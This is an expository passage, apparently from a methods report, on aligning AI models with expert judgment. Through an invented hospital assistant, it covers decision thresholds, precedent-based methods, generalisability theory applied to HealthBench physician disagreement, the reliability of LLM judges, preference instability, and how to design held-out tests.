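If the probability of an emergency is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for urgent advice and 20p for routine advice. Urgent advice is therefore better when 20p exceeds 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 4.8%).

The assistant thus uses the same two numbers to decide how to respond to every message, including kinds of message the panel never saw. The table therefore takes little work to produce and is easy to inspect. But it assigns the same penalty to every missed emergency, and the quality of the advice depends on the assistant's estimate of p. If the assistant underestimates the danger in carers' messages, it will give the wrong advice even if the penalties are right.

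Clinicians may also be unsure whether a missed emergency is 20 or 40 times as bad as a needless trip. Changing −20 to −40 in the table lowers the threshold to 1/41, or about 2.4%. To check the figure, the hospital could show clinicians messages with roughly a 3% chance of being an emergency and ask what the assistant should reply. If they want it to give urgent advice, −20 is too mild.

### Describing the decision-maker

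Experts who face the same facts can still decide differently because one sticks to protocol and another takes more risks. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, built a set of 62 medical triage scenarios around six such attributes:

- protocol focus, or keeping to the rules even when an exception seems sensible
- fairness, or treating people alike whatever their group or past actions
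- risk aversion
- continuing care, or staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones
- moral desert, or favouring patients who behaved well
- utilitarianism, or doing the most good for the group as a whole

Each possible answer to a scenario shows a high or low level of an attribute. If attributes determine decisions, a hospital could measure an expert on six scales and apply the result to any new case.

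Hu and colleagues gave language models a description of the target, such as high risk aversion, and counted how often they chose the matching answer. The best method was to ask the model five times with the target description and five times with its opposite, then subtract each answer's votes under the opposite description from its votes under the target description. With this method, Llama 2 13B, a small model by current standards, was right 83.0% of the time for high targets and 86.4% for low ones.

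*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) compares newer models on the same scenarios. Describing the target raised the accuracy of four general-purpose language models from about 50% to between 65.7% and 75.3%. They started near 50% because a model that receives no target gives the same answer whether the target is high or low, so it is right for one of the two. Two versions of Kaleido, a model that estimates whether a value is relevant to a choice and whether it supports that choice, reached 80.7% and 82.6%.

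Neither study shows that attributes predict what experts do. Interviews with triage experts helped identify the attributes, but cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios, and each labelled the answers to their own. They intended the labels to be obvious to any human reader. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise which option is, for example, risk-averse. To establish transfer, someone would have to measure clinicians on the six scales and then predict their choices in cases they had not seen.

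Ravichandran and colleagues also tried their system on opinion polls answered by real people, with region, education and income as the attributes. Describing the attribute raised a language model's average accuracy by 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points, compared with 15.7 to 25.5 points on the triage scenarios. The comparison is not quite fair, because income predicts a person's opinions less well than dislike of risk predicts a risky choice. Still, a hospital should not expect the triage figures to hold for its own clinicians.

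### Judged cases as precedents

A developer can also compare each new case with cases that people have already judged, instead of using scales and weights. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, borrow this idea from courts that follow precedent. Their method first retrieves the judged cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new case. A person or a language model then marks each one as a precedent, or as inapplicable because an important fact differs. The decision follows from the judgments people made in the precedents.

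The method depends on scenario coverage as much as a reward model does. With the invented hospital's original scenarios, a question about ibuprofen for a toddler would retrieve only adult cases, and whoever marks the precedents would have to reject them all.

Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. One was to predict whether a comment had been kept or removed in each of three Reddit communities. The other was to predict how toxic two groups of people would find a social media post, on a scale from 1 to 5. The human judges were 35 members of the Reddit communities and 60 crowd workers, none recruited as experts. Language models did the same tasks. For comparison, other decisions relied on the communities' written rules or on guidelines for rating toxicity.

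Precedents led to more accurate decisions than written rules in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 points for language models. In the fifth group, a Reddit community called AmItheAsshole, the differences were not statistically significant. The results for language models are firmer. If we divide the usual 5% significance level by five to allow for the five comparisons, three of the four gains for language models remain significant, but at most one of the gains for people does.

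The judges also gave their own verdicts after reading the retrieved cases. In the four groups where precedents helped, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on written rules. The gain appeared only when the decision followed automatically from the cases the judge had marked. People were apparently better at recognising a comparable case than at acting on it. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, with the judges' own verdicts 20 points more accurate than decisions based on the rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators' tolerance of ambiguous posts contributed to the unusual results, but they had too little data to check.

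In this test, the right answer was whatever the group had decided before. That standard suits a community's norms better than drug doses, because a group bound by precedent repeats its mistakes as well as its good decisions.

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) address how to obtain judged cases. They collected 33 requests for legal advice, many from Reddit, and held six workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts discussed which kind of reply would suit each request, from a refusal to specific advice, and named the facts their answer depended on. One request came from a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The experts wanted to know where the company operates, whether children play the games, and what its terms of service say. A language model then wrote new versions of the request, changing one such fact at a time.

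In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of reply would be. In Coyne's terms, these ratings may carry authority, but they are poor evidence of whether legal advice is correct. Feng and colleagues propose the method and illustrate it with examples, so the evidence on accuracy comes from the later experiment by Chen and Zhang. The workshop question is useful in any case, because if the hospital asks its clinicians which missing fact would change their answer, it learns which kinds of message its scenarios should distinguish.

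Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that past decisions can support several rules equally well, a problem that better retrieval does not solve. Suppose the hospital's clinicians told one carer to bring in her father, who had refused his tablets for two days, and told another, whose father had refused them for one day, to wait until morning. A third carer writes after a day and a half of refusals. Both precedents are relevant, but they do not determine what to tell her. Judges in this position turn to justice, policy or principle, and Caputo favours combining rules and cases for AI systems too. The essay is a legal argument, not an empirical test. It dates largely from spring 2024, and Caputo has since begun working with the researchers who developed both of the methods above.

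### What experts say and what they do

Much expert knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it fully. If the hospital asks its clinicians for the rules needed to settle cases, their answers may therefore be incomplete. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied what happens when a model is given experts' own accounts of how they judge.

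Three researchers in language technology and six people from the IT industry scored business proposals on six dimensions, such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They then filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each dimension, and the reasons for their scores on some example proposals. Lin and colleagues then tried to make a language model reproduce each expert's scores through model editing. This technique changes selected parts of a trained model, and researchers usually apply it to facts.

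Given only an expert's background, the edited models matched that expert's score exactly between 20.3% and 38.6% of the time. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. The median change was a drop of 2.9 percentage points, and the largest was a drop of 13.3. When the models were also given the experts' reasoning on examples, accuracy was lower than with the background alone for seven of the nine.

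Several features of the study weaken its evidence that experts cannot describe how they score proposals. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which may be too small to make good use of written criteria. Accuracy counted only exact matches, so missing the expert's score by one point counted the same as missing it by three. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, and may have described a tidier process than the one they had followed. Some of the falls in accuracy are also tiny. One expert's percentages would fit a change in just one of 43 predictions. If criteria made no difference and rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as seven to one would still occur about 7% of the time.

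The study also tested only one way of using criteria, which was to edit them into a model. A stronger model could instead read them as a written standard while it grades a reply, and criteria that fail in one of these uses may work in the other.

Examples of the experts' actual scores helped more consistently. When Lin and colleagues put a few scored proposals in the prompt of the unedited model, accuracy rose for all nine experts, in one case from 9.4% to 30.4%. In a separate test, editing the model with a single scored proposal raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 8.0 points, depending on the proposal. This fits the experience with precedents, where judged cases contained information that written rules lacked.

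Even an expert's own scores can change. When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The others moved by one point, more often up than down. Criteria written in the meantime could therefore describe an expert's current standards accurately and still not match the earlier scores. The invented hospital can reduce this problem by asking clinicians for their reasons as they choose between two drafts. It can then check whether those reasons help predict the same clinicians' later choices.

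## Measuring how much the result depends on the experts and cases sampled

In a study by Lin, Hirota and colleagues, experts rescored business proposals after three months, and most of the scores changed. The invented hospital would also get somewhat different data from its twelve clinicians on another day, and different data again from twelve other clinicians or another 240 scenarios. Generalisability theory is a way to measure the size of each difference. It comes from educational testing, where a mark can depend on the examiner and the question as well as on the student.

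### Splitting the variation

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) describes a two-stage analysis. A generalisability study estimates how much each source of variation contributes to differences in scores. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable scores would be under other designs, such as one with more raters.

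The analyst starts by writing each judgment as a sum:

score = overall mean + expert + case + criterion + occasion + interactions + random error

The expert term is how lenient an expert is overall. An interaction is a difference that appears only for particular combinations, such as a certain expert with a certain kind of case. For example, a clinician who is strict only about messages concerning children adds to the expert-by-case interaction. One who interprets the word "clear" more strictly than colleagues adds to the expert-by-criterion interaction. The variance of each term is called a variance component. If the terms are independent, the components add up to the total variance.

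In this invented example, three clinicians score the same four replies from 1 to 5.

| Reply | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If the clinicians differed only in leniency and the replies only in quality, every score would equal the reply's mean plus the clinician's mean minus 3. The scores for replies 1 and 2 fit this formula exactly. For reply 3, B's score is one point higher than the formula gives and C's is one point lower. For reply 4, B's is one point lower and C's is one point higher.

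The next step is to calculate a mean square for each source, which is its sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary:

- clinicians: 4 × (1² + 0² + 1²) / 2 = 4
- replies: 3 × (1² + 0² + 0² + 1²) / 3 = 2
- remainder: (1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / 6 = 0.67

The remainder also inflates the other two mean squares, so the analyst subtracts it from each. The variance component for clinicians is (4 − 0.67) / 4 = 0.83, and the component for replies is (2 − 0.67) / 3 = 0.44. Leniency accounts for 43% of the total variance, the quality of the replies for 23%, and the remainder for 34%.

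Twelve scores are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a real study can use the same arithmetic. When the true variance is close to zero, the subtraction sometimes gives a negative estimate. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, sets such estimates to zero, as is usual.

That study also had only one score for each combination of student, task and scoring method, as the example has only one for each clinician and reply. With a single score, nobody can tell whether C dislikes reply 3 or scored it carelessly. Telling the two apart requires asking C to score reply 3 again.

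### Projecting other designs

Averaging scores across clinicians divides the error variance by the number of clinicians, but what counts as error depends on how the hospital uses the scores. If it only wants to know which reply is better, differences in clinicians' leniency cancel out, because every clinician scored every reply. With three clinicians, the error variance is 0.67 / 3 = 0.22. The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance in the averages that reflects real differences between replies. It is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.22) = 0.67 with three clinicians and would be 0.89 with twelve.

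Leniency matters if the hospital sends only replies that average above 3.5, because three generous clinicians would let more replies through. The error variance becomes (0.83 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.5, and the corresponding coefficient, called dependability, is 0.47. Twelve clinicians would raise it to 0.78. The same panel is therefore more reliable for ranking replies than for applying a pass mark.

In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 openly available language models with different prompts and scoring rules to make 880 raters, and applied each to 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in summed symptom scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. Dependability was 0.11 for a single model with one prompt and answer format, and rose to only 0.53 when scores were averaged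 over all 11 models, five prompts and three formats.

Many of these raters ranked people fairly well but differed in how readily they flagged them for further assessment. Two models with almost equal ranking accuracy would have flagged 24 and 80 people out of 100. Among raters that met a common standard of ranking accuracy, two picked at random disagreed on 40% of participants. Using 40 labelled participants to reset the thresholds cut this to 20%. The raters then flagged similar numbers of people but still disagreed on which ones, and changing the thresholds cannot fix that.

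### Fixed or sampled

Experts contribute sampling error only if they stand for a larger group. Suppose the hospital will always ask the same twelve clinicians and lets them set the standard. How lenient they are is then part of the standard, and the experts are a fixed source of variation. If the hospital instead wants to know what clinicians in general would prefer, it could just as well have asked another twelve, so the experts are a sampled source of variation (statisticians call it random).

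Song and colleagues treated their raters as sampled because they wanted to draw conclusions about raters they had not used. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats test questions and prompt wordings as sampled but language-model judges as fixed, since researchers usually choose a judge on purpose and do not seek to generalise to a population of models. Messing's confidence intervals nevertheless allow for new judges, so for a fixed panel they are too wide and contain the true value 99–100% of the time instead of 95%.

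Treating a source as fixed always makes the result look more precise. A developer who does so should narrow the claim, such as from "clinicians prefer the new assistant" to "our twelve clinicians prefer it". Treating the experts as sampled assumes that the panel resembles a random draw from the wider group. Twelve colleagues from one hospital may share habits that no variance component estimated from their data can measure.

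### Where HealthBench's physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas applied this approach to the 60,896 judgments by 186 HealthBench physicians and split the variance as follows:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

A typical physician marks criteria as met about seven percentage points more or less often than average (the square root of 0.0043 is about 0.07). Differences in strictness are therefore not the main reason physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 points. The criterion being judged explains only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and it has more effect on whether a response passes than on whether physicians agree about it.

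Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as noise from physicians reacting differently to particular cases and from individual physicians being inconsistent. But their model has no term for the case, which here means one response judged against one criterion, so the remainder also includes differences between cases. For example, if one response tells the patient to call an ambulance and another does not, that difference goes into the remainder even if all the physicians agree about both responses.

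HealthBench's other results allow a rough test of this reading. The probability that two physicians disagree about a case is always twice the variance of physicians' judgments within that case. For example, if 80% of physicians would say that a response meets a criterion, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the probability of disagreement is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. In HealthBench, pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which implies a variance within cases of about 0.110. Subtracting 0.0043 for general leniency leaves 0.106 for the two kinds of noise.

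Real differences between cases, rather than disagreement, account for the other 0.042 (0.1477 − 0.106), or about 28% of the remainder. The two kinds of noise therefore make up about 59% of the total variance instead of 81.8%. They are still by far the largest source, which supports a weaker form of the study's main conclusion.

To find out what makes physicians disagree, Borgohain and Mariathas used labels that other physicians had given to some of the conversations. The labels distinguish missing or unclear information from questions that have no settled answer in medicine.

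| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share with disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds that physicians disagreed were more than twice as high when information was missing, but did not detectably differ when the medicine was ambiguous. The link with missing information is an association, because nobody supplied the missing details and asked the physicians again. The labels for missing information and medical ambiguity also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

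The invented hospital would do better to keep the incomplete messages and tell its clinicians how to judge replies to them, for example whether a good reply should ask for the dose before giving advice. Filling in the missing details would make the scenarios too polished.

Knowing in advance which messages need more clinicians would also help. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from an embedding of each case's text, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. The predictions had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.485, no better than chance. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed case gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Simple features such as the length of the response reached 0.58. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed.

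These failures do not show that disagreement is random. 94.1% of the cases had only two physicians judging them, and two physicians will agree half the time on a case that divides the profession evenly. Even a perfect measure of how divisive a case is would therefore predict the recorded disagreements imperfectly. For now, though, the hospital has no good way to identify divisive messages from their text and has to find them by asking several clinicians.

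### How much error more judgments remove

Suppose a developer has HealthBench's variance components and plans a new study with 12 physicians and 34 criteria. The physicians will make 720 judgments, each on a different case, and every physician and criterion gets an equal share. If the developer treats both physicians and criteria as sampled, the standard error of the average score is

√(0.0043/12 + 0.0286/34 + 0.1477/720) = √(0.00036 + 0.00084 + 0.00021) ≈ 0.037

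An average of 76% of criteria met would have a 95% margin of about seven percentage points either way. Treating all 720 judgments as independent would give a standard error of only 0.016, or a margin of about three points.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 12 physicians, 34 criteria, 720 judgments | 0.037 |
| Ten times the judgments (7,200) | 0.035 |
| Twice the physicians (24), 720 judgments | 0.035 |
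| Twice the criteria (68), 720 judgments | 0.031 |
| 12 physicians, 34 fixed criteria, 720 judgments | 0.024 |
| 12 physicians, 34 fixed criteria, 7,200 judgments | 0.019 |

Making ten times as many judgments barely reduces the error, because it shrinks only the last of the three terms. Doubling the number of physicians reduces the error by about as much with the same total number of judgments. If the developer cares only about these 34 criteria, the criteria count as fixed and the largest term drops out.

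The first figure may be somewhat too high. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed physicians to differ in how they apply each criterion, the criterion component fell by half. If the half that was removed comes from those differences, the developer can divide it by the 408 combinations of physician and criterion, which lowers the standard error to about 0.032.

The standard error of 0.037 also depends on the assumption that every judgment concerns a different case. If all twelve physicians judged the same 60 cases, the variance of 0.042 from real differences between cases would be divided by 60 instead of 720, and the standard error would rise to 0.045. But a study needs shared cases to measure disagreement between physicians, which is why the hospital's earlier plan included 60 shared scenarios.

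Comparing two assistants is a different problem, because a judge who is strict with both does no harm. The damage comes from judges who favour one of them. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this with nine language-model judges that scored 42 systems, made from 14 language models with three prompts each. The error variance in such a comparison is

σ²(system × item) / items + σ²(system × judge) / judges + σ²(rest) / (items × judges)

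where an item is a test question. The number of items does not appear in the middle term. If a judge likes the style of one assistant, that preference affects the thousandth item as much as the first. With a single judge and unlimited items, the generalisability coefficient can therefore never exceed

σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

On questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, this limit was 0.600 for a judge drawn from all nine models and 0.798 for one drawn from the six current models. In a separate run with the test's own instructions and rating scale, two judges reached a reliability coefficient of 0.75 with 30 items each, while one judge needed 77 items. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items.

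The same algebra applies to people. In a dataset where three experts had rated machine-written summaries, Anand found that the variance from experts favouring particular systems was 0.34 times the variance between the systems. The limit is therefore 1 / 1.34, or about 0.75, for one expert and about 0.90 for three. These figures come from one aspect of one older summarising task, so they don't indicate what clinicians would achieve.

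Having the language models choose between two answers instead of scoring each one helped more than adding judges, and it raised the limit for a single judge to 0.986. That estimate rests on only 11 systems, but the experts who judged Chinese paintings also agreed more closely on choices than on scores. In choices between two answers, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the invented hospital should vary which draft its clinicians see first.

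Collecting more data from one judge can even make a result more misleading. Messing took 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers, calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt, and checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five prompts. With 100 comparisons, they did so about as often as they should, but with 2,000 they did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval around that one judge's view.

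A large panel can also agree on the wrong answer. When Anand went from one language-model judge with 10 items to nine judges with 50 on the summaries, the generalisability coefficient rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but the correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### Asking the same people again

HealthBench cannot show how much of the physicians' disagreement comes from individual inconsistency, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could account for 20–40% of the remaining disagreement. They base this on a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Diagnosing biopsies is a different task from the one in HealthBench, so the range is little more than a guess.

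Studies of kidney allocation give more detailed evidence, although their participants came from online survey panels and were not recruited as clinicians. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked who should receive the only available kidney. Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 pairs over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features changed to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

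Boerstler and colleagues define instability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that differ from that person's most common answer. Instability was 1% or less on pairs where almost everyone preferred the same patient. On the four pairs that divided the participants, the averages in the paper's tables range from 10% to 14%, although its abstract gives a range of 10–18%. In the larger study, 47 of the 52 people changed at least one answer to a repeated pair.

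This measure understates how often two answers from the same person conflict. On the pair with 14% instability, two of a person's answers picked at random would differ roughly a fifth of the time.

People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. This is a problem for anyone training a model, because close calls provide the most information about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

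Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. People may be more consistent than this small gap suggests, because each single-session model was trained on far less data than the models used to compare different people. Even when a simulated participant followed one rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

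A larger follow-up gave similar results. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, and was higher for pairs with more trade-offs between the patients. Models' error rates were also 5–16% higher for people with unstable answers than for those with stable ones. People who drop out of a repeated survey may be less careful than those who stay, so the figures could be too low for the whole group.

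Knowing how stable each person's preferences are does not necessarily improve predictions. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) added a measure of stability to models trained on data from 30 and 80 participants in a Duke University kidney survey. Accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

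How a developer should treat a changed answer depends on why it changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients over time, while others varied without any clear direction. Averaging a person's answers makes sense if the variation is random, but less sense if the person has reconsidered and changed their mind, since the later answer may then deserve more weight. But someone who considers fewer features may have found a principle or may just be tired, and a developer can't tell which from the choices alone.

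The invented hospital could have each clinician judge 20 of the scenarios again after a month and explain any change. This would take 240 judgments, a twelfth of the original 2,880. If two clinicians disagree on 22% of scenarios and a clinician contradicts their own earlier choice on 12%, halving these rates gives a total variance of 0.11, of which 0.06 comes from inconsistency. Inconsistency would then account for about 55% of the disagreement, and repeated judgments would average it out. The other 45% would be lasting differences between clinicians, and the hospital would have to recruit more of them to learn how common each view is.

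## Testing predictions on unseen cases

Repeated judgments show how consistent the invented hospital's clinicians are, but they don't show whether the reward model can predict the clinicians' choices. To test that, the hospital trains the model on some of the 2,880 choices and compares its predictions with the rest. The meaning of the result depends on which choices the hospital keeps out of training.

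### Four ways to hold out data

Suppose the hospital sets aside a random fifth of the choices for testing. All twelve clinicians judged every scenario, so for a typical test choice, the training data still contain about nine of the other eleven clinicians' choices between the same two drafts. A model can then do well by memorising which draft won. If any two clinicians agree on 78% of scenarios, as the hospital assumed earlier, even a lookup table of each pair's winner would score about 87%. The table would have no entry for a new pair of drafts, so it would do no better than chance on that pair. This problem is called leakage, because information about the test answers reaches the model during training.

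Holding out whole scenarios removes exact duplicates but not near-duplicates. If the hospital wrote four versions of a message by changing the patient's age, three may end up in training and the fourth in the test. The hospital should group scenarios into families, such as all versions of one message, and keep each family on one side of the split. A stricter test leaves an entire kind of message out of training. Training without chronic care messages and testing on them is the closest the hospital can come to testing how well the predictions will hold for carers, whose messages the panel never saw.

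The hospital can also train the model on nine clinicians' judgments and test it on those of the other three, which shows whether it has learned more than the habits of particular people. But all twelve judged the same scenarios, so the lookup table would again score about 87%. Only a test that holds out families and clinicians together removes both shortcuts.

| Held out | Shared by training and test | Claim that a good result supports |
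|---|---|---|
| Random judgments | Scenarios and experts | The model can fill in this panel's missing answers |
| Whole families of scenarios | Experts | It predicts this panel on new situations of the sort sampled |
| Whole experts | Scenarios | It predicts similar experts on the same scenarios |
| Families and experts | Neither | It predicts similar experts on new situations |

One split can provide the last three results. If the hospital holds out three clinicians and 60 scenarios, it trains on 9 × 180 = 1,620 choices. That leaves 540 choices by familiar clinicians on new scenarios, 540 by new clinicians on familiar scenarios, and 180 by new clinicians on new scenarios. Suppose the model scores 75% on the first group, 84% on the second and 74% on the third (invented figures). Most of the loss in accuracy then comes from new scenarios, so the hospital should spend its next money on more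 scenarios rather than more clinicians of the same sort. This test doesn't measure how well the model predicts the choices of clinicians at other hospitals.

Trying many versions of a model on the same test and reporting the best one also causes leakage. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) avoids this by splitting survey questions into three sets. The paper uses language models to simulate survey respondents, then weights the respondents so that their combined answers match the public's. The first set of questions helps create the respondents, the first and second sets determine the weights, and the third is used only for the final score. Across 14 rounds of a US survey, the mean squared error on the third set was 0.014, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points.

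Those test questions came from the same surveys as the training questions, so they do not test transfer to a new subject. Wang and colleagues also used the World Values Survey to test transfer between places. On average, a varied set of simulated people could matter more than generating them for the right place, but generating them for the place helped on questions where cultures differ. The study covers the general public, not experts, but a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the questions on which transfer was hardest.

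### Counting the evidence correctly

Suppose the model predicts 75% of the 720 choices that all twelve clinicians made on 60 held-out scenarios. If the choices were independent, the 95% margin would be about three percentage points either way. But the model predicts the same winner for everyone, so when it picks the wrong draft it is wrong about most of the twelve at once. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the variance by

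1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of choices per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the model's successes on the same scenario. If each clinician independently sides with the majority view 87% of the time, ρ is about 0.39 and the factor is 5.3. The margin grows to about seven points, and the 720 choices are worth only about 135 independent ones.

The hospital can resample whole families. It draws as many families as it has, with replacement, recalculates the accuracy, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. For a claim about clinicians in general, it has to resample clinicians as well. Three held-out clinicians are too few to estimate how much clinicians vary. The hospital can rotate the held-out group until every clinician has had a turn, although twelve clinicians is still a small sample.

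### The noise ceiling

No model can predict every choice when experts disagree with one another and with themselves. The highest accuracy any predictor could reach is called the noise ceiling. It is probably higher than the rate at which experts agree, which was 77.5% for HealthBench's physicians.

Suppose each expert matches the majority view with probability q. Two experts agree if both match it or both miss it, which happens with probability

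q² + (1 − q)²

If two experts choose independently between two options and agree 77.5% of the time, each sides with the majority about 87% of the time. A model that always predicts the majority view would therefore match a single expert's judgment about 87% of the time. A second expert would match it less often, because that expert also sometimes departs from the majority. A model that scores 77.5% predicts only as well as one typical expert and may have room to improve by almost ten points.

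This calculation assumes that there are two possible answers, that experts depart from the majority independently, and that q is the same for every expert and every case. The last assumption is the least plausible, since some cases are much harder than others. At the opposite extreme, experts might agree completely on 55% of cases and split evenly on the other 45%. They would still agree 77.5% of the time (55% plus half of 45%), but no model could do better than that, because any answer to an evenly split case matches an expert only half the time. If experts judge independently, the ceiling lies between 77.5% and the figure calculated above. Estimating it more precisely would require more than two judgments per case, which is all HealthBench has for most cases.

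The ceiling also depends on what the model has to predict. If the right answer is the majority of three experts and q is 0.87, a perfect model scores about 95%, because a majority of three differs from the wider majority less often than a single expert does. A model that knows which expert is judging can also learn that person's lasting preferences, so only the person's inconsistency limits it. In the invented hospital, clinicians repeat their earlier choice 88% of the time, and the same formula gives a ceiling of up to 94%. This limit also makes the 75.8% accuracy in the heart transplant study hard to judge without knowing how often the participants would have repeated their answers.

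A mistake that all the experts share raises their agreement, and the ceiling with it.

### Reweighting to the deployment mix

In this invented example, the reward model predicts the clinicians' majority choice on 90% of medication scenarios, 80% of symptom scenarios and 70% of chronic care scenarios. To estimate accuracy in use, the hospital averages these figures, weighting each by how often that kind of case appears in real messages rather than in the panel's scenarios.

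| Kind of message | Accuracy | Panel's share | Points added | Deployment share | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 90% | 50% | 45 | 40% | 36 |
| Symptoms | 80% | 40% | 32 | 25% | 20 |
| Chronic care | 70% | 10% | 7 | 15% | 10.5 |
| Carers | Unknown | 0% | 0 | 20% | 0 to 20 |
| Total | | | 84 | | 66.5 to 86.5 |

The model is 84% accurate on the panel's mix of messages. In use, its accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5%, if it is wrong about every carer's message, to 86.5%, if it is right about all of them. Averaging over only the other three kinds of message gives 83.1%, but using that figure as an estimate of accuracy in use assumes that carers' messages are about as easy as the rest.

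The lower limit is pessimistic, but the model could still be wrong about carers' messages more than half the time. This could happen if it has learned to favour confident replies and clinicians want replies to carers to begin by asking what the patient has already taken. A small test would remove most of this uncertainty. If the hospital tested the model on 100 carers' messages and the model got 70 right, estimated accuracy in use would be 80.5%, and the remaining uncertainty about carers would change that estimate by less than two points either way. Chronic care would then be the larger concern, because its 70% is based on only 24 scenarios and could be off by 18 points.

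### Why weighting needs overlap

Importance weighting does the same calculation case by case. Each test case gets a weight equal to its kind's share in use divided by its share in the test, which is 0.8 for medication, about 0.63 for symptoms and 1.5 for chronic care. For carers, the share in the test is zero, so the weight can't be calculated. The method therefore requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case that occurs in use must also be in the test.

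A token amount of overlap isn't enough. If the hospital added one carer scenario to the 240, that scenario would get a weight of about 48 and decide a fifth of the result. Estimated accuracy would be 86.5% if the model got it right and 66.5% if it got it wrong, so the estimate would always land on one end of the earlier range. A standard measure of how much information weighted data contain is the effective sample size:

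(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is about 219 for the original 240 scenarios, reweighted to the three kinds they cover, and about 23 after the hospital adds the single carer case. Weighting has the same limitation in training, where it can give chronic care more influence on the reward model but cannot supply missing judgments about carers.

The panel's cases also have to overlap with the system's on every feature that changes the right answer, and the hospital's labels may not record all of those features. The panel saw many medication questions, but all of them were about adults, so weighting by kind of question would hide the lack of questions about children.

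Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a related limit on predicting AI agents. They suppose an observer has seen an agent's decisions and their outcomes in one environment and wants to predict its choice in a new one. They also assume that the agent knows the true effects of its decisions in the first environment and always chooses what it expects to work best.

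In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments in a new environment where another drug holds every patient's blood pressure at a fixed level. In the original data, 40% of patients had that blood pressure. The first treatment worked for all of them and the second for half. Nobody has seen how either treatment would work for the other 60% at that blood pressure, so the first treatment's overall success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and the second's anywhere from 20% to 80%. The first could be up to 40 percentage points worse than the second or up to 80 points better, so an observer cannot tell which one the AI will choose.

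The range shrinks as the new condition becomes more common in the old data. If the results followed the same pattern but more than two thirds of the original patients had that blood pressure, the first treatment would be the better choice even in the worst case. Bellot and colleagues show that the observer cannot narrow the range further with the same data unless they add assumptions. A pharmacologist could often supply good ones. The hospital might also have reason to think that carers' messages resemble patients' messages, but it should report that belief as an assumption rather than a test result.

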